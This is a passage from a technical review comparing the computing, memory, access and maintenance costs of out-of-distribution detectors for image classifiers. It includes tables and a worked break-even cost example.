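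The extra computation needed for gradients is easier to predict. ODIN needs a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass, and Macêdo and colleagues estimate that inference therefore takes at least three times as long and uses at least three times as much energy. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) uses gradients to find and suppress certain features. Its full version needs three to four times as much computation as maximum probability when scoring one image at a time, and an approximation that avoids the second forward pass cuts this by nearly half.

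Storing gradients can also take a lot of memory. *GradPCA* (2025) stores up to about one gradient vector per class. If each vector covered all 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50, 1,000 classes would need about 100 GB. The developer can reduce the memory needed by using only some of the weights or storing fewer vectors.

Most of EOOD's extra computation is the entropy estimate, which compares the feature maps of all channels with one another. If a block's input and output each have 640 channels of 8 × 8 values, there are 204,480 pairs of channels to compare. Comparing them for the output entropy and again for the joint entropy takes about 39 million multiplications, under 1% of the roughly 5 billion in a WideResNet-28 of that width. The search for nearest neighbours may still run less efficiently on a graphics card than ordinary network layers do, but Yang and colleagues published no running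 times that would show whether it does.

Some methods run a network many times per image. The weight-entropy method of de Mathelin and colleagues needs one pass for every set of weights it draws. For detectors that use diffusion models, Rouzoumka and colleagues count one network evaluation per image for their own method, ten for DiffPath and 364 for a method based on reconstruction. They did not time the reconstruction method because it required too much computation. If one evaluation took 5 ms, 364 would take about 1.8 seconds.

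A network trained with IsoMax classifies and scores an image as quickly as an ordinary one. A few post-hoc methods, which score a fixed network, match this speed. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) reports 0.53 ms per CIFAR-10 image with or without its score. The score measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

### When classes are added

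Gupta and colleagues sort detectors by what they need after each update of a classifier that learns new classes in batches.

| After an update | Detectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing to refit | Maximum probability, entropy, energy, largest logit, ODIN, ASH, SCALE |
| Refit statistics or settings | Mahalanobis distance, ViM, OpenMax, SHE, ReAct, DICE, temperature scaling |
| Train again with the detection method | Outlier Exposure, LogitNorm, PixMix |

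Detectors in the first row still need a new threshold. Refitting statistics requires keeping the old images, which is harder than the computation itself. The computation usually takes little time. At 5 ms per image, running all 1.28 million ImageNet training images through a network takes under two hours.

The results of retraining are harder to predict because the detection loss can interfere with the method that stops the classifier forgetting old classes. The next table shows how three training methods changed accuracy and AUROC, in percentage points, when a network learned CIFAR-100 in ten batches. LogitNorm removes differences in the size of the logits during training, and PixMix mixes training images with pictures of fractals. Accuracy is averaged over all the updates, and the detection score is the maximum class probability.

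| How the classifier learns | Outlier Exposure: accuracy / AUROC | LogitNorm: accuracy / AUROC | PixMix: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all data so far | −3.7 / +2.4 | +0.1 / +1.4 | +1.0 / +2.0 |
| Replay | −0.3 / +6.9 | +2.4 / +3.7 | +2.1 / +3.2 |
| BiC | −6.2 / +7.4 | −24.3 / +2.2 | +1.2 / +3.3 |
| iCaRL | −32.8 / −7.6 | −16.5 / −0.4 | +4.3 / +3.0 |
| DynamicER | +6.9 / +2.5 | +0.1 / +0.6 | +4.4 / +1.6 |

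Replay trains on the new classes together with stored images of old ones. BiC also corrects the network's bias towards recent classes, iCaRL assigns each image to the nearest class average, and DynamicER adds new parts to the network. Outlier Exposure makes iCaRL much worse on both measures but improves DynamicER on both. A developer who plans frequent updates therefore has to test the detection loss together with the update method, because good results from a single training run do not predict results after updates.

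Refitted detectors also depend on the update method. Mahalanobis distance, weak in most of these tests, did 12 points better with iCaRL than on a network trained on all the data. Both methods rely heavily on class averages, which may be why they work well together.

### When the data drift

A new camera or a change of season can lower the scores of ordinary images without adding any classes. Suppose a system receives 10,000 ID images a day and its threshold rejects 5% of them. If the change raises that share to 20%, staff have to review 2,000 images a day instead of 500. The developer can reset the threshold with recent images, but someone first has to confirm that those images show known classes.

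Some detectors update themselves as they process inputs. DART, the method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), keeps two running averages of the features, one for inputs it classifies as in-distribution and one for those it classifies as out-of-distribution (OOD). It updates both after every batch and scores an input by its distance to each. DART needs no labels or retraining, but the batches must contain enough OOD images.

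With ImageNet as the ID dataset and iNaturalist as the OOD dataset, DART's AUROC was 96.5% when half of each batch was ID and 70.3% when 90% was. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the averages more slowly raised the 70.3% to 96.2%, and the AUROC was still 89.2% when 99% of the images were ID. Balanced batches are hard to arrange at the start of a real deployment, since that requires knowing which inputs are OOD.

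DART can also mistake ID images for OOD images and vice versa. When the researchers corrupted the ID images severely and the OOD images only mildly, AUROC fell below 1%. They consider this combination unlikely when all images come through the same camera. Still, a detector that changes during use needs continued monitoring, which a fixed score mostly avoids.

### A worked example

Suppose a company already runs an image classifier and is considering three detectors that would work equally well. A graphics card costs $2 an hour and staff time $100 an hour. The company expects to add classes four times. The figures below exclude costs common to all three detectors, such as classifying images and retraining the classifier to recognise new classes.

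- **Retrained loss.** One training run takes 10 GPU-hours, and tuning and testing the changed classifier take 20 staff hours. Scoring is free, and each update needs 2 extra staff hours.
- **Reusable auxiliary network.** Training takes 48 GPU-hours, about as long as for Learning by Erasing, and fitting and testing take 5 staff hours. The network scores single images in 3 ms each, and each update needs 1 staff hour.
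- **Heavy post-hoc score.** Fitting and testing take 5 staff hours. Scoring takes 30 ms per image, close to the slow Mahalanobis measurement on CIFAR-10, and each update needs 1 staff hour.

A million images at 30 ms each take 8.3 GPU-hours, or $16.67. The costs are then as follows.

| Detector | Set-up | Per million inputs | Per update | Total, 1 million inputs | Total, 100 million | Total, 2 billion |
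|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained loss | $2,020 | $0 | $200 | $2,820 | $2,820 | $2,820 |
| Auxiliary network | $596 | $1.67 | $100 | $998 | $1,163 | $4,329 |
| Heavy post-hoc score | $500 | $16.67 | $100 | $917 | $2,567 | $34,233 |

The volume at which retraining becomes cheaper than the post-hoc score is the difference in fixed costs divided by the difference in cost per input:

N = [S₁ − S₂ + U(u₁ − u₂)] / (c₂ − c₁)

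Here 1 stands for the retrained loss and 2 for the post-hoc score. The difference in fixed costs is $1,520 + 4 × $100 = $1,920, so N is about 115 million inputs. By the same calculation, the auxiliary network becomes cheaper than the post-hoc score at 6.4 million inputs, and the retrained loss becomes cheaper than the auxiliary network at about 1.1 billion.

These volumes depend heavily on the assumptions. With 40 updates instead of four, retraining becomes cheaper than the post-hoc score only above 331 million inputs. If new weights required another $200,000 of clinical testing, that threshold would be 12 billion. If the post-hoc score were entropy, which has no measurable cost per input, retraining would never become cheaper.

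The example also leaves out the cost of false alarms, which can exceed all the other costs. Suppose checking a rejected image takes 30 seconds. The 500 daily rejections then cost $417 in staff time, whereas scoring 10,000 images at 30 ms each costs 17 cents. If retraining let the company accept 96% of ID images instead of 95% without missing more OOD images, it would save 100 checks, or $83, a day. This would repay the extra $1,920 in about 23 days. When people check the rejected images, a small improvement in detection can therefore outweigh a large increase in computing costs.

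A system with a strict deadline needs a fast score even if it sees only a few images a day. If it must decide within 10 ms, for example, it can't use a score that takes 30 ms to compute.

### What access each method needs

A method may be affordable but impossible because the developer lacks access to part of the classifier or its data.

| The developer has | Available methods |
|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Maximum probability, entropy, GEN, temperature scaling |
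| Logits | Also energy and the largest logit |
| Features and ID images | Also Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM |
| Activity of earlier layers and ID images | Also GRAM and EOOD |
| Gradients | Also ODIN and, with labelled ID images, GradPCA |
| Permission to change the weights, and labelled ID images | Also training losses, with outliers if available |
| ID images but no access to the classifier | An auxiliary network |

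A developer can apply temperature scaling with only the probabilities, because their logarithms equal the logits minus a constant that doesn't affect softmax at any temperature. The energy score does depend on that constant, so it requires the logits. If a service returns only the five highest probabilities, the developer can still use the maximum probability but can only estimate the entropy. If it returns only a label, the developer can't compute any of the output scores.

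Tuning can require extra data. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the settings of their post-hoc methods on a validation set with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. A score without settings, such as entropy, does not need this data.

### Large pretrained models

Developers often cannot retrain a large pretrained model, because training costs too much or the owner does not release the weights. If the weights are public, developers can compute scores from the frozen model with moderate time and memory. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) reports that a simple score comparing an image with class names takes 3.2 ms per image and 0.39 GB of graphics memory on a medium-sized version of CLIP. Voyager, which combines scores from 12 layers and weights them separately for each image, takes 4.2 ms and 0.43 GB. Choosing the layer weights accounts for 0.1 ms of that time. These times include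 running CLIP itself, so for a developer who already uses CLIP as the classifier, scoring adds only a small part of them.

More computation can improve detection without changing the model's weights. The method in *TINS* (2026) adjusts CLIP's text prompts during deployment. Raising the number of adjustment steps from 0 to 40 lowered FPR95 from 21.8% to 6.7%, but speed fell from 263 to 105 images per second, and the method needed up to 2 GB of additional memory. It also needs gradients through CLIP's text encoder, so it would not work with a model available only through an online service.

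A detector can need a lot of storage even when the model is frozen. The detector in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* needs 8 GB to store features from DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, and statistics about how densely those features cluster. The statistics that Barkley and colleagues fitted to DINOv3 features take up far less space.

A developer who uses a closed model can run an open one such as DINOv3 in front of it and reject unfamiliar images before sending them on. This detector keeps working if the provider replaces the closed model, whereas a threshold on the closed model's probabilities may become wrong. But the open model compares images with the developer's in-distribution images, so it cannot identify which inputs the closed model handles badly.

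### Which conditions favour which method

Entropy or another output score is the natural starting point when the developer has little access to the classifier, the classes change often, or each image must be scored quickly. These scores need so little computation and maintenance that a more demanding detector is worth using only if it detects more out-of-distribution images.

A score based on features suits a developer who can read the network's internal layers and keep the training images. Of these scores, Mahalanobis distance is better when memory is short, and nearest neighbours are practical if a sample of the training images is enough. Scores that use gradients or many passes through the network make sense for small numbers of images without tight deadlines, especially if changing the weights would mean repeating expensive tests.

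An auxiliary network is a good option when it can work with several classifiers, when someone else has already trained it, or when the classifier's weights are unavailable.

Retraining is easiest to justify before the first deployment, when the developer has to train and test the classifier anyway. After that, it is worthwhile only if a very large number of inputs would otherwise go through a slow scoring method, or if better detection would prevent enough errors and manual checks to justify the new tests. Outlier training also requires a supply of suitable images and someone to check them again after each update.
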